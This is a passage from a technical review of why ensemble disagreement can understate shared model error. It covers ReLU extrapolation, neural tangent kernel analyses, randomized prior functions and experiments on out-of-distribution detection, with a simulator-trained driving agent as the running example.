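The ensemble with mostly shared errors has more than four times the error variance of the other ensemble but less than a fifth of its disagreement. Adding members would hardly help, because even infinitely many would reduce the variance of the mean error only to 0.81, which corresponds to an effective size of 1.23.

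Disagreement between ensemble members can still be useful if it grows in the same situations as the error they share. Where training examples are sparse, the members may disagree more and also share a larger error. Disagreement would then understate the error but still rank the situations correctly, and a detector needs only the ranking. The formulas allow this but don't guarantee it.

### Why predictions alone cannot reveal the shared part

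In the earlier example, three members predicted speeds of 10, 12 and 14 metres per second. The shared part of their error is zero if the true speed is 12, and 7 if the true speed is 5. No calculation that uses only the predictions can distinguish these cases.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a general proof. They add an arbitrary function *h* of the situation to the truth and subtract it from every member's error. Each prediction is the sum of truth and error, so the predictions stay the same while the shared error changes by *h*. The proof still holds if errors are assumed to average zero over all situations, because *h* can itself average zero, for instance by being +7 in half the situations and −7 in the other half.

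In Afrin and Shihab's setting, the truth is the quality of a response. Each judge's score is that quality plus an offset for the prompt and an error specific to the response. Much of their paper is about putting different judges' scores on a common scale. The two variance formulas and the proof use only addition and subtraction, so they apply to any ensemble that predicts numbers on one scale, including one trained in a simulator.

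Identifying the shared error requires either an assumption about its structure or an anchor, which is a measurement of the truth from outside the ensemble. For the car, the anchor could be a speed sensor. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies language models that simulate human users and attributes 58% of their error variance to error the models share. A correction estimated on seven countries reduced the average error on other countries from 0.194 to 0.129.

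Anchors also have errors. If the anchor is a sensor whose noise has a variance of 0.3, the first ensemble in the table appears to have a mean-error variance of 1.148 instead of 0.848, while its disagreement stays the same, so the noise looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors with independent noise solve this problem, because independent noise does not contribute to the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. However, when they used 80 pairs of responses to arithmetic problems to bound the ensemble's error, the bound was valid but too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

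### How choosing the best candidate exploits a shared error

An agent may use an ensemble to choose actions as well as to predict. A planner might score *K* possible manoeuvres and pick the one with the highest average score. A manoeuvre can score highly because it is good or because the ensemble overestimates it, so the winner's score tends to be too high.

Afrin and Shihab bound this effect. If the error of the average score has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian distribution with variance *v*, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

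$$b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where *b* is an offset common to all candidates. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds *t* falls roughly as exp(−*t*²/2*v*). With *K* candidates, errors of size *t* become rare once *K* times this chance drops below 1, which happens at *t* = √(2*v* ln *K*).

For Gaussian errors, *v* is the variance of the mean error. With no offset and 32 candidates, the bound is about 2.4 for the ensemble with mostly shared errors and 1.2 for the one with only individual errors. With 1,000 candidates, the bounds are about 3.4 and 1.7. Adding infinitely many members to the first ensemble would lower its bound for 32 candidates only from 2.42 to 2.37.

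The offset *b* raises or lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. A shared error does affect the choice if it differs between candidates. Suppose every member overrates staying in lane when an ambulance is behind, but rates pulling over correctly. The planner then stays in lane, and every member scores that option highest. Afrin and Shihab bound the resulting loss, the gap in true quality between the best candidate and the chosen one, by 2√(2*v* ln *K*).

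These are upper limits. For independent Gaussian errors, the largest error among the candidates approaches √(2*v* ln *K*) as *K* grows, but the chosen candidate may not be the one with the largest error. The bound applies to a planner if *v* describes the errors on the candidates it actually considers, so a value estimated from simulated errors may not hold on the road. If the search uses earlier scores to propose new candidates, the bound also requires the errors to stay within the same limits whatever the search has already found.

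Averaging reduces the part of the error that is specific to each ensemble member. In a test that chose the best of 32 answers to arithmetic problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than single judges did, and the share of correct choices rose by 2.8 percentage points.

### Sources of shared error

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, identify five sources of model error besides noise in the data. The model class may contain no function that matches the truth. Training may systematically miss the best function in the class, often because of regularisation, a deliberate preference for simpler functions. The training sample may be unrepresentative by chance. The random starting weights and data order may affect the result. The data the model meets in use may follow a different distribution from the training data.

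Members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their starting weights and data order. Everything else contributes to *c*, including chance variation in the training sample, because all members train on the same sample. Giving each member a resampled copy moves some of that variation into *u<sub>j</sub>*, but the members still share a model class, a training method and a simulator. For example, if the simulator gives tyres too much grip, every resampled copy contains that error.

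*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also concludes that these ensembles capture only the uncertainty due to randomness in training. In its experiments, this part appeared to be larger than the part due to random sampling of the training data, which may explain why ensembles often work well. The comparison covers only variation between models, so it leaves out errors that every model makes.

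Ensemble members can make the same error even inside the training range. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and flattens on the right. The data on the left contained almost no noise, but regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations. The members missed the curve in much the same way, so their disagreement stayed low. Each network also estimated the noise in the data, and these estimates included the error from the poor fit. Anyone reading the output would therefore have mistaken that error for noise that no amount of data could remove.

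### Straight-line predictions outside the training range

Outside the training range, the error that ensemble members share depends on how networks extrapolate. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit's response is two straight lines joined at a kink, so the whole network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, the function has no more kinks and follows a straight line.

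Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how fast this happens for a network with two layers. They assumed squared-error training in an idealised limit, in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. Let *v* now stand for a direction from the origin and *t* for the distance travelled along it. As *t* grows, the network *f* satisfies

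$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h$$

for any further step *h*, where the slope β<sub>*v*</sub> depends on the training data and the direction. To bring the slope within ε of β<sub>*v*</sub>, *t* has to be only on the order of 1/ε. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions just outside the training range explained more than 99% of their variation.

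Suppose five such networks learn *x*² from examples between 0 and 1. The true slope at 1 is 2, and past 1 the networks' predictions have slopes of 1.8, 1.85, 1.9, 1.95 and 2.0. At *x* = 4 each network predicts 1 plus three times its slope, which gives values from 6.4 to 7.0, but the true value is 16. The average prediction, 6.7, is too low by 9.3, about 44 times the predictions' standard deviation of 0.21.

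The spread grows in proportion to the distance from 1, but the error grows roughly with the square of that distance, so the spread becomes a worse measure of the error as the query moves further out. At *x* = 2, the error is about 16 times the spread. A detector could still raise an alarm at *x* = 4 if the networks agreed to within 0.01 throughout the training range, because the spread of 0.21 would then be unusual. It would fail if the networks left the range with nearly equal slopes, or if its threshold had to allow for larger disagreements on familiar inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an ensemble of this kind, whose members extrapolated in the same direction and disagreed far too little to reveal their large error.

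Braking distance has the same mathematical form, because it grows with the square of speed. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 100 metres to stop from 40. If a network trained on speeds up to 20 extrapolated in a straight line from there, it would predict 75 metres at 40. Every member of an ensemble of such networks would underestimate the distance by the same 25 metres.

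Linear extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that their network then learns that function everywhere, given enough data and training examples that cover every direction from the origin. They also found that networks extrapolate well when a designer builds the right non-linearity into them. For example, giving the braking model squared speed as an input would make the relationship linear. But that choice uses knowledge of physics, and data from the training range alone would not show that it was needed.

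### High confidence far from the data

A classifier becomes highly confident if one class's score keeps growing linearly relative to the others. Classifiers typically compute a score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier's score for "cat" gains 0.5 on its score for "dog" with every unit of distance in some direction. If the scores start equal, the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 73% after 2 units, 99.3% after 10 and 99.995% after 20, even if the input looks nothing like a cat.

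Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for almost any input *x*, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows in the scaled input α*x*. This requires only that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any region where the network is linear, a condition that ordinary training would hardly ever violate. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence.

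The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can still produce confident errors on them. The theorem also covers only single networks. Two networks in an ensemble could each become certain of a different class, and their disagreement would reveal the problem. They won't disagree if the same class's score grows fastest in every member, which may happen if the training data favour that class in the direction the input grows.

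Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training examples, behave differently. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks assign nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far enough from all the examples. As with the detectors that assume a minimum distance, this ensures low confidence on unfamiliar inputs only if they are far from familiar ones.

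### What disagreement measures in very wide networks

In the same infinitely wide limit, each member's prediction has an exact formula. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split it into two parts, which can be written as

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i + \Big[f_j^0(x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\,f_j^0(x_i)\Big]$$

The training inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* have labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, and *f<sub>j</sub>*<sup>0</sup> is the random function that member *j* computes before training. The weights *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) depend on the architecture and the training inputs and are the same for every member. The first sum minus the truth is therefore the shared error *c*, and the bracket is the individual error *u<sub>j</sub>*.

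The labels appear only in the first sum, so they don't affect disagreement. Suppose one ensemble learns *x*² from inputs between 0 and 1, and another uses the same inputs to learn a function that is zero everywhere. Both have the same expected disagreement at *x* = 4, but the first ensemble's average prediction there is far too low, while the second's is exactly right.

Random network distillation trains one network to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights, and uses the imitation error as a novelty score. It never uses the task's labels. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that in the infinitely wide limit, the expected squared imitation error equals the ensemble's variance, up to a constant factor. In this limit, the ensemble's disagreement measures how unfamiliar an input is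 to that architecture, so it can flag unusual inputs but contains no evidence about whether the answer is right.

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) show in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) differ slightly between members when networks have finite width, as real networks do. Some of the extra disagreement this causes depends on the labels, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/width.

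Another way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates lets wide networks keep learning new internal features, and disagreement between ensemble members can then disappear. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves for a simple linear network that, as width grows, the trained output at every input converges to a value that doesn't depend on the random start. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that the variance between random starts falls in inverse proportion to width. If this also holds away from the training data, making every member wider would lower disagreement there even if the shared error stayed the same.

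Researchers often justify ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior variance at an input measures how much the remaining plausible functions differ there. He and colleagues explain that the variance of an ensemble of very wide networks is a posterior variance if two kernels, or measures of similarity between inputs, are multiples of each other. One kernel describes the random functions before training, and the other describes how training on one input changes the output at others. The condition holds when training adjusts only the last layer, but not when it adjusts every layer, as it normally does.

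Even when only the last layer is trained, the match between ensemble variance and Bayesian posterior variance depends on infinite width. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) study finite models with fixed random features and a trained last layer, each with more features than training examples. They prove that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The variance between members is therefore the average squared change in the prediction if one member became infinitely wide. This means the members agree on a wrong answer when an infinitely wide model would give the same one. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance between members is proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance. For more realistic features it generally isn't, and in tests with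 ReLU features the two differed substantially.

### Restoring disagreement with prior functions

One reply is that ordinary ensembles lack a good prior. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) adds one directly. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random function *p<sub>j</sub>* and a network *f<sub>j</sub>*, which is trained so that the sum fits a slightly perturbed copy of the data. Near the training examples, the network compensates for the random function and the members agree. Elsewhere, nothing forces it to compensate, so the members can disagree. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the members are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, but for neural networks they are only approximate.

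In the *x*² example, each network would learn *x*² minus its random function for inputs between 0 and 1, and continue in a straight line outside that range. Suppose that at *x* = 4 the five random functions differ from their own straight-line continuations by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. If we ignore the small differences in slope, the members predict −3.3, 1.7, 6.7, 11.7 and 16.7. Their average is still 9.3 too low, but their standard deviation is now about 7, so the ensemble no longer looks certain.

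If the random prior function is itself a ReLU network, it may be nearly straight over the relevant range, and the trained network's straight line then cancels most of it. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, using a test curve with separate clusters of training data. Disagreement collapsed between the clusters both for a plain ensemble and for one with ReLU prior functions, but stayed high when they built the prior functions from random cosine waves.

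The cosine waves follow an explicit rule about similarity. The correlation between a prior function's values at two inputs a distance *d* apart is

$$k(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between *x* = 1 and *x* = 4 is about 0.01, so fitting a training example at 1 barely constrains the prior's value at 4. With ℓ = 10, the correlation is 0.96, and the same training example removes about 91% of the variance at 4. The designer also chooses the height of the waves. Waves a tenth as high would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.7 in the example, compared with an error of 9.3. Data between 0 and 1 can help the designer make these choices, but not confirm that the function keeps varying in the same way up to 4.

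He and colleagues derive a random function to add to each member, which supplies exactly the variance that an ordinary very wide ensemble lacks. They prove that the result is a Bayesian posterior whose variance is never smaller than the ordinary ensemble's. When trained on flight delays from early in a year, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon afterwards and better on flights later in the year. When trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters from various typefaces, they made far fewer confident errors than ordinary ensembles, but a harder pair of image collections showed no clear difference. He and colleagues caution that more variance is not always better, because every practical model is wrong to some degree.

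Even exact Bayesian inference isn't guaranteed to be uncertain on novel inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, imagine a prior over only two functions, which differ everywhere. Data from a small region can rule one out, which leaves no uncertainty anywhere else. They found that the priors implied by common network architectures also produce uncertainty that doesn't follow the distribution of the training data.

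D'Angelo and Henning also argue that there is a trade-off between good generalisation and high uncertainty on novel inputs. A prior belief that vehicles of similar size require similar driving would help a car handle a new model of van, but would also make it more certain about an ambulance. Without that belief, the car would be uncertain about both and would raise more false alarms.

Favourable test results for prior functions can depend on information that a developer would not have. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found prior functions crucial for improving on plain ensembles, but it drew them from the same process that generated the data. In practice, the developer has to choose a distance that reflects which situations really differ. Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend their cosine prior for cases where ordinary distance between inputs meaningfully measures similarity. But ordinary distance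 between two camera images may be a poor guide to whether they call for the same action.

Prior functions cannot help with aliasing, because each random function has only one value at *z*. They also cannot help when the consequences of a familiar input have changed, because every member's network has already learned to cancel its random function at that input.

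## Controlled experiments on ensembles outside their training range

An experimenter who chooses the true function can measure an ensemble's error anywhere, including far from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues did this in *Exactness at Inference* to compare that error with how much the ensemble's members disagree.

### A wave beyond its training range

The main target was a wave that spreads from the origin like a ripple on a pond:

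$$f(x,y) = \sin(x^2 + y^2)$$

Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of six networks on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, all in one quarter of the plane, and tested it at distances from 2.2 to 4. The wave stays between −1 and 1, so a model that always predicted zero would be wrong by at most 1. The ensemble's error was above 4, and its disagreement was less than a quarter of that error.

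Anyone who knew that the wave repeats could answer 56.3% of these distant queries from the training data alone. The wave depends only on *u* = *x*² + *y*² and repeats whenever *u* grows by 2π, or about 6.28. The training data cover values of *u* from 1 to 4.84. A query with *u* = 8 has the same answer as one with *u* = 1.72, which lies in the training range, but a query with *u* = 6 has no match there.

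| | Answerable queries (56.3%) | Other queries (43.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble error | 4.43 | 4.21 |
| Disagreement as a fraction of error | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Mean distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Mean disagreement | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The mean disagreements are lower than the fractions imply, presumably because the two rows use different averages. Answerable queries tended to score as more doubtful than unanswerable ones on both distance and disagreement. In a random pair with one query of each kind, the answerable query was farther from the training data 69% of the time, and the ensemble disagreed more about it 67% of the time.

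This happens because of where the wave repeats. The unanswerable queries lie 2.20 to 2.70 and 3.34 to 3.68 from the origin, and the answerable ones lie 2.70 to 3.34 and 3.68 to 4.00 from it. The band closest to the training data is therefore unanswerable and the farthest is answerable, and neither distance nor disagreement uses any information about the period.

This result is evidence against using ensemble disagreement to measure what the data determine. It is weaker evidence against using disagreement to warn of errors, because the ensemble was about equally wrong in all four bands and a user would have wanted a warning in each.

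A second target, 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the origin, produced a worse ratio of disagreement to error. At untrained distances the ensemble's error was 2.42 and its disagreement about 0.22, a ratio of 0.09, because the members all continued in straight lines in the same direction. Rocha and colleagues also built the rotational symmetry into an ensemble, whose members calculate *r* exactly and learn only how the answer depends on it. This helped at untrained angles, where the error stayed near 0.05 and the disagreement was larger than the error. It did not help at untrained distances, where the error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble, and the disagreement was still no reliable guide to it.

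### Recovering the exact rule

Rocha and colleagues propose replacing the fitted network with a rule recovered exactly from the training data. Their search program builds formulas from *x*, *y* and a fixed list of operations, and scores each by its fit to that data, with a penalty for extra parameters. For the wave, it found sin(*x*² + *y*²) with a mean squared error of 8.8 × 10<sup>−33</sup>, which is within rounding error. The best formula that was not equivalent to this one fitted about thirty orders of magnitude worse. On the answerable queries, the recovered rule was off by 1.3 × 10<sup>−16</sup>.

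Such a fit is strong evidence that the formula is right, but a good fit by a neural network is much weaker evidence. Networks built from sine units fitted the wave's training data ten to a hundred times better than ReLU networks, but their errors at distances they weren't trained on were still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. The sine network with the best fit was among the worst at extrapolating.

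The search can succeed only if the right operations are on its list. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the list, the program returned a wrong formula without any warning. Comparing candidates would not have exposed the error, because the wrong formula scored better than the others by more than the required margin. The only other sign was a mean squared error of 0.022 on the training data, which noisy measurements could easily hide. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. On benchmarks, existing programs still fail to recover a substantial fraction of known equations.

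The recovered rule also assumes that the wave repeats, which the data do not show because the training points cover only 61% of one period. The repetition comes from choosing a sine over every other function with the same shape on that stretch. As with the unanimity principle, the guarantee holds only if the true function is in the chosen class. For a simulator-trained agent, the search would at best recover the simulator's rule, including any errors in its physics.

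### Disagreement compared with a single model's confidence

Earlier work on photographs had already raised doubts about ensembles. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement between an ensemble's members contains any information that a single model's confidence lacks. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty equals its members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. If one member gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an uncertainty of 0.5, so their disagreement is 0.32. If both members had answered 50–50, the ensemble's uncertainty would also be 0.5, but their disagreement would be zero.

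Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They tested the ensembles on photographs of the same classes that came from new sources or were artificially corrupted. Members of the same ensemble disagreed more on these shifted photographs than on familiar ones. But the difference almost vanished between familiar and shifted photographs about which the individual members were equally unsure. Disagreement had risen because each member had become less confident, and a single model would also have shown that drop in confidence.

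Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that performed equally well overall. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same photographs. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on shifted ones. They still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve accuracy, but warn against assuming that disagreement within an ensemble reliably measures uncertainty when the data shift.

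Those photographs all belonged to classes the networks were trained on. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on images outside those classes. The nine collections of test images included wildlife, colonoscopy frames and random noise. The table gives the AUROC for three scores. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes.

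| Score | Average over nine collections | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the five networks | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Average of the five networks' entropies | 0.881 | 0.917 |

The ensemble improved detection of novel images, but mainly because it averaged five separate detectors whose mistakes partly cancelled. Disagreement between the networks, used alone, detected novel images less well than a single network did, because networks can disagree strongly only when they are confident. On most of the novel images each network was unsure, so their spread-out predictions were similar.

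The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Researchers had picked its images because a trained network was confident about them. The result is encouraging because such images are unknown unknowns for that network. But picking images by one network's mistakes favours errors peculiar to that network, which others may not share.

Later work largely supports the doubts. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that pass information along the links of a graph, such as a road map. Ensemble members barely disagreed on any dataset, and the ensembles captured little more uncertainty than a single member did. Young argues more generally that the spread of the members' predictions need not equal the epistemic uncertainty, whether or not training determines the prediction.

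### Predictions that drift towards a constant

The low confidence that Xia and Bouganis observed on novel images may be part of a wider pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that a network's predictions often approach one constant value as inputs become less familiar. This value is roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. For ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each.

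Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets of images and text, with three training objectives. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small separate model to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to a constant value. They traced this to the network's internal signals, which grow weaker from layer to layer when the input is unfamiliar. Fixed offsets learned in training then dominate the output. The pattern did not hold for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

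This drift usefully makes a classifier less confident on unusual inputs, but it may also make ensemble disagreement less useful, because members trained on the same data drift toward nearly the same constant. If five networks that predict a car's speed all fell back on the average speed in the training data, they would agree with each other no matter how fast the car was going.

Kang and colleagues showed how a designer can use the drift. Their agent earned 1 point for naming the right class of a photograph, lost 4 for a wrong class, and got 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a blind guess earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant policy is to abstain. An agent trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the photographs became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because its training did not include that option. Kang and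 colleagues left multi-step decisions to future work. Like Plaut's abstaining agent, theirs works only if there is a safe default action and the input looks unusual.

A drift towards a constant seems to contradict the straight lines in Rocha's experiments. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two by limiting their claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation, a step that rescales internal signals. This excludes classifiers, whose outputs are bounded, and most large networks, which use normalisation. Rocha and colleagues add that drifting may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurdly large one.

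With a toy function like the wave, the experimenter knows the true value everywhere and can see exactly how a method fails, but the test doesn't show how often large networks with camera inputs fail in that way. Successes call for the same caution, because Xia and Bouganis point out that the usual demonstrations that disagreement grows away from the training data also rely on toy problems with few dimensions. Image benchmarks test realistic networks, but researchers usually choose novel images that come from a different source, show a new class or are visibly corrupted. The benchmarks rarely include scenes that look ordinary but require a different action, and their images don't change in response to the network's output.

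### Disagreement under graded perturbations

Ensembles do better when the experimenter disturbs familiar inputs by increasing amounts. De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, trained five networks to correct a spacecraft's gyroscope, using 100 logs from a mission simulator. They disturbed the sensor readings at three strengths, with noise, vibration, drift and periods when the star tracker's reading froze. Disagreement among the networks rose at each step, with very little overlap between levels. The networks' own estimates of noise also rose, but overlapped more between levels.

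De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues caution that the result applies to controlled shifts and does not show a general ability to detect novelty. Their paper is also unclear about whether training used the disturbed readings. They write that it never did, but also that they retrained the ensembles with the perturbations. If the second statement applies to the reported results, the disturbances were not entirely new to the networks.

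In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) moved examples with extreme values of two features out of the training data and into the test set. On California house prices, the ensemble's typical error almost doubled, from about 0.097 to 0.18, and its disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.386. The higher disagreement was about twelve times the squared error, so the ensemble greatly overstated its error. On a diabetes dataset, the same procedure barely changed either measure, so in both cases disagreement correctly indicated whether the shift affected accuracy.

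In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the shift made a clear difference. They trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on simulated cars with sloping fastback rears, then tested them on notchbacks and on estate cars, which resemble fastbacks less than notchbacks do.

| | Notchback | Estate car |
|---|---|---|
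| AUROC for telling the new style from fastbacks | 0.562 | 0.883 |
| Increase in pressure error | 3.7% | 34.6% |
| Increase in disagreement about pressure | 0.7% | 10.8% |

The ensemble's members disagreed only slightly more on notchbacks than on fastbacks, but the ensemble was also only slightly less accurate on them. Disagreement rose clearly on estate cars, although much less than the error did. Before any correction, ranges that should have contained 95% of the true values on fastbacks contained only 68%. Tangsali and colleagues widened the ranges by factors of 2.6 to 3.4, calculated on separate fastbacks, and they then contained about 95% for all three styles. The correction thus succeeded on the two unfamiliar styles, even though it was calibrated only on simulated data from the familiar one.

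In all three studies, the shift changes the networks' input, and the error tends to grow with the size of that change. The studies mostly compare whole conditions, and averaging over many cases can reveal a small rise in disagreement that would be hard to see in a single case. They also test whether disagreement rises, whereas Rocha and colleagues test whether it is as large as the error, so both sets of results could hold for the same ensemble. None of the three studies removes the feature that distinguishes a safe case from a dangerous one.

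Ensemble members can share an error and barely disagree, even without a visible shift. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that predict how a bumper beam deforms. Nine had average errors of about 2.5% on new simulations. But at one point on the beam, they agreed so closely on a biased prediction that the true value lay within two standard deviations of their average for only 5% of the crash. Under a large shift, disagreement can also fail to rank predictions by their error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 near the training data but only 0.027 under random actions.

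### Training members to disagree

If ordinary training leaves the members too similar, a designer can train them to differ. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) does this with a batch of unlabelled images that mixes familiar and novel ones. The method makes several copies of a trained classifier. One copy trains further with every unlabelled image labelled "cat", another with every one labelled "dog", and so on. All copies also keep training on the correctly labelled examples.

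The copies are slow to learn a false label for a familiar image because many similar training examples carry the right one. A novel image has no such examples, so each copy soon learns its own false label for it and the copies disagree. Țifrea and colleagues stop training at this stage. With further training, the copies would also learn the false labels on familiar images and disagree on those, so the detector would raise many false alarms.

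In one test, five CIFAR10 classes were familiar and the other five were novel. Forced disagreement raised the AUROC to 0.89, from 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. At a threshold that caught 95% of the novel images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 61% to 43%, which is still too high for most uses. A simpler detector, trained only to separate the labelled training images from the unlabelled batch, reached an AUROC of 0.85, so the unlabelled images themselves may account for much of the gain. On a harder test with 100 classes, the simpler detector did worse than an ordinary ensemble, and forced disagreement raised the AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.81.

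Half of each unlabelled batch was novel, a far larger share than a driver would meet on the road, although Țifrea and colleagues report that the method also works with a much smaller share. They designed it for settings such as a hospital that retrains its detector every week on recent X-rays. For a car, the batch would have to come from real roads and already contain ambulances, so the method could not flag the first ambulance.

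In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) avoid the need for novel images by making ensemble members disagree on difficult training images. Five ordinary members hardly ever disagreed, giving an average of 1.05 different labels to a normal ImageNet photograph and 1.09 to a slightly corrupted one. The ensemble that best detected corruption gave five different labels to both normal and corrupted photographs, so the number of labels could not distinguish them. The detector had to rely on a finer score based on the members' probabilities. This score averaged 3.98 on normal photographs, 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones.

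A differently tuned version worked better for new classes, giving an average of 1.36 labels to a normal photograph and 4.68 to a wildlife photograph from outside the known classes. However, these figures describe the ensembles that performed best on the novel test images, and a developer who had not seen those images would not know which version to use. Forcing members to disagree also improved accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, an ensemble of 50 ordinary members was right 38.8% of the time, while one of 50 diversified members was right 50.6% of the time.

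Another option is to train on artificial novelty. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several output layers to label clean satellite images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies. This requires no real novel data, but the layers learn to disagree about blur and may not disagree about a sharp image of something new.

### Mixing architectures and pretraining

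Ensemble members can also differ in design. Abe and colleagues built each ensemble from four networks drawn at random from a group with similar accuracy, so one ensemble could contain several architectures. On photographs unlike the training data, these mixed ensembles did no better than a single model that was equally accurate on familiar photographs.

Other results are more favourable but harder to interpret. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), an ensemble with small variations in architecture reduced the average error in predicted vehicle positions from 0.65 to 0.58. Its members also differed in capacity, so the variety of designs may not explain the whole gain. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines eleven existing models of the forces between atoms and gives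 more weight to the more accurate ones, so that a poor model's errors aren't mistaken for uncertainty.

Language models from different developers differ in their pretraining data as well as their design. *DiscoUQ* (2026) compared teams of five copies of one model with teams that mixed two models, Qwen and Llama. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the mixed teams disagreed on 49.2% of questions and the single-model teams on 54.3%, probably because the weaker model tended to follow the majority. But the mixed teams' disagreements were more informative, and one detector based on disagreement scored 0.881 with them, compared with 0.798 with the single-model teams. How often an ensemble disagrees is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is as a detector.

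Separate pretraining could help a driving agent if one ensemble member had learned about ambulances from real photographs. The member would retain that knowledge only if it still received camera images and its later training in the simulator did not teach it to ignore them.

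## Controlled experiments on spurious features and confident detectors

Training rewards only correct answers on the training data, so it doesn't push a network to encode features that never change those answers. A network can learn to ignore ambulances this way. It may also come to rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer.

### How a spurious feature leads to a confident error

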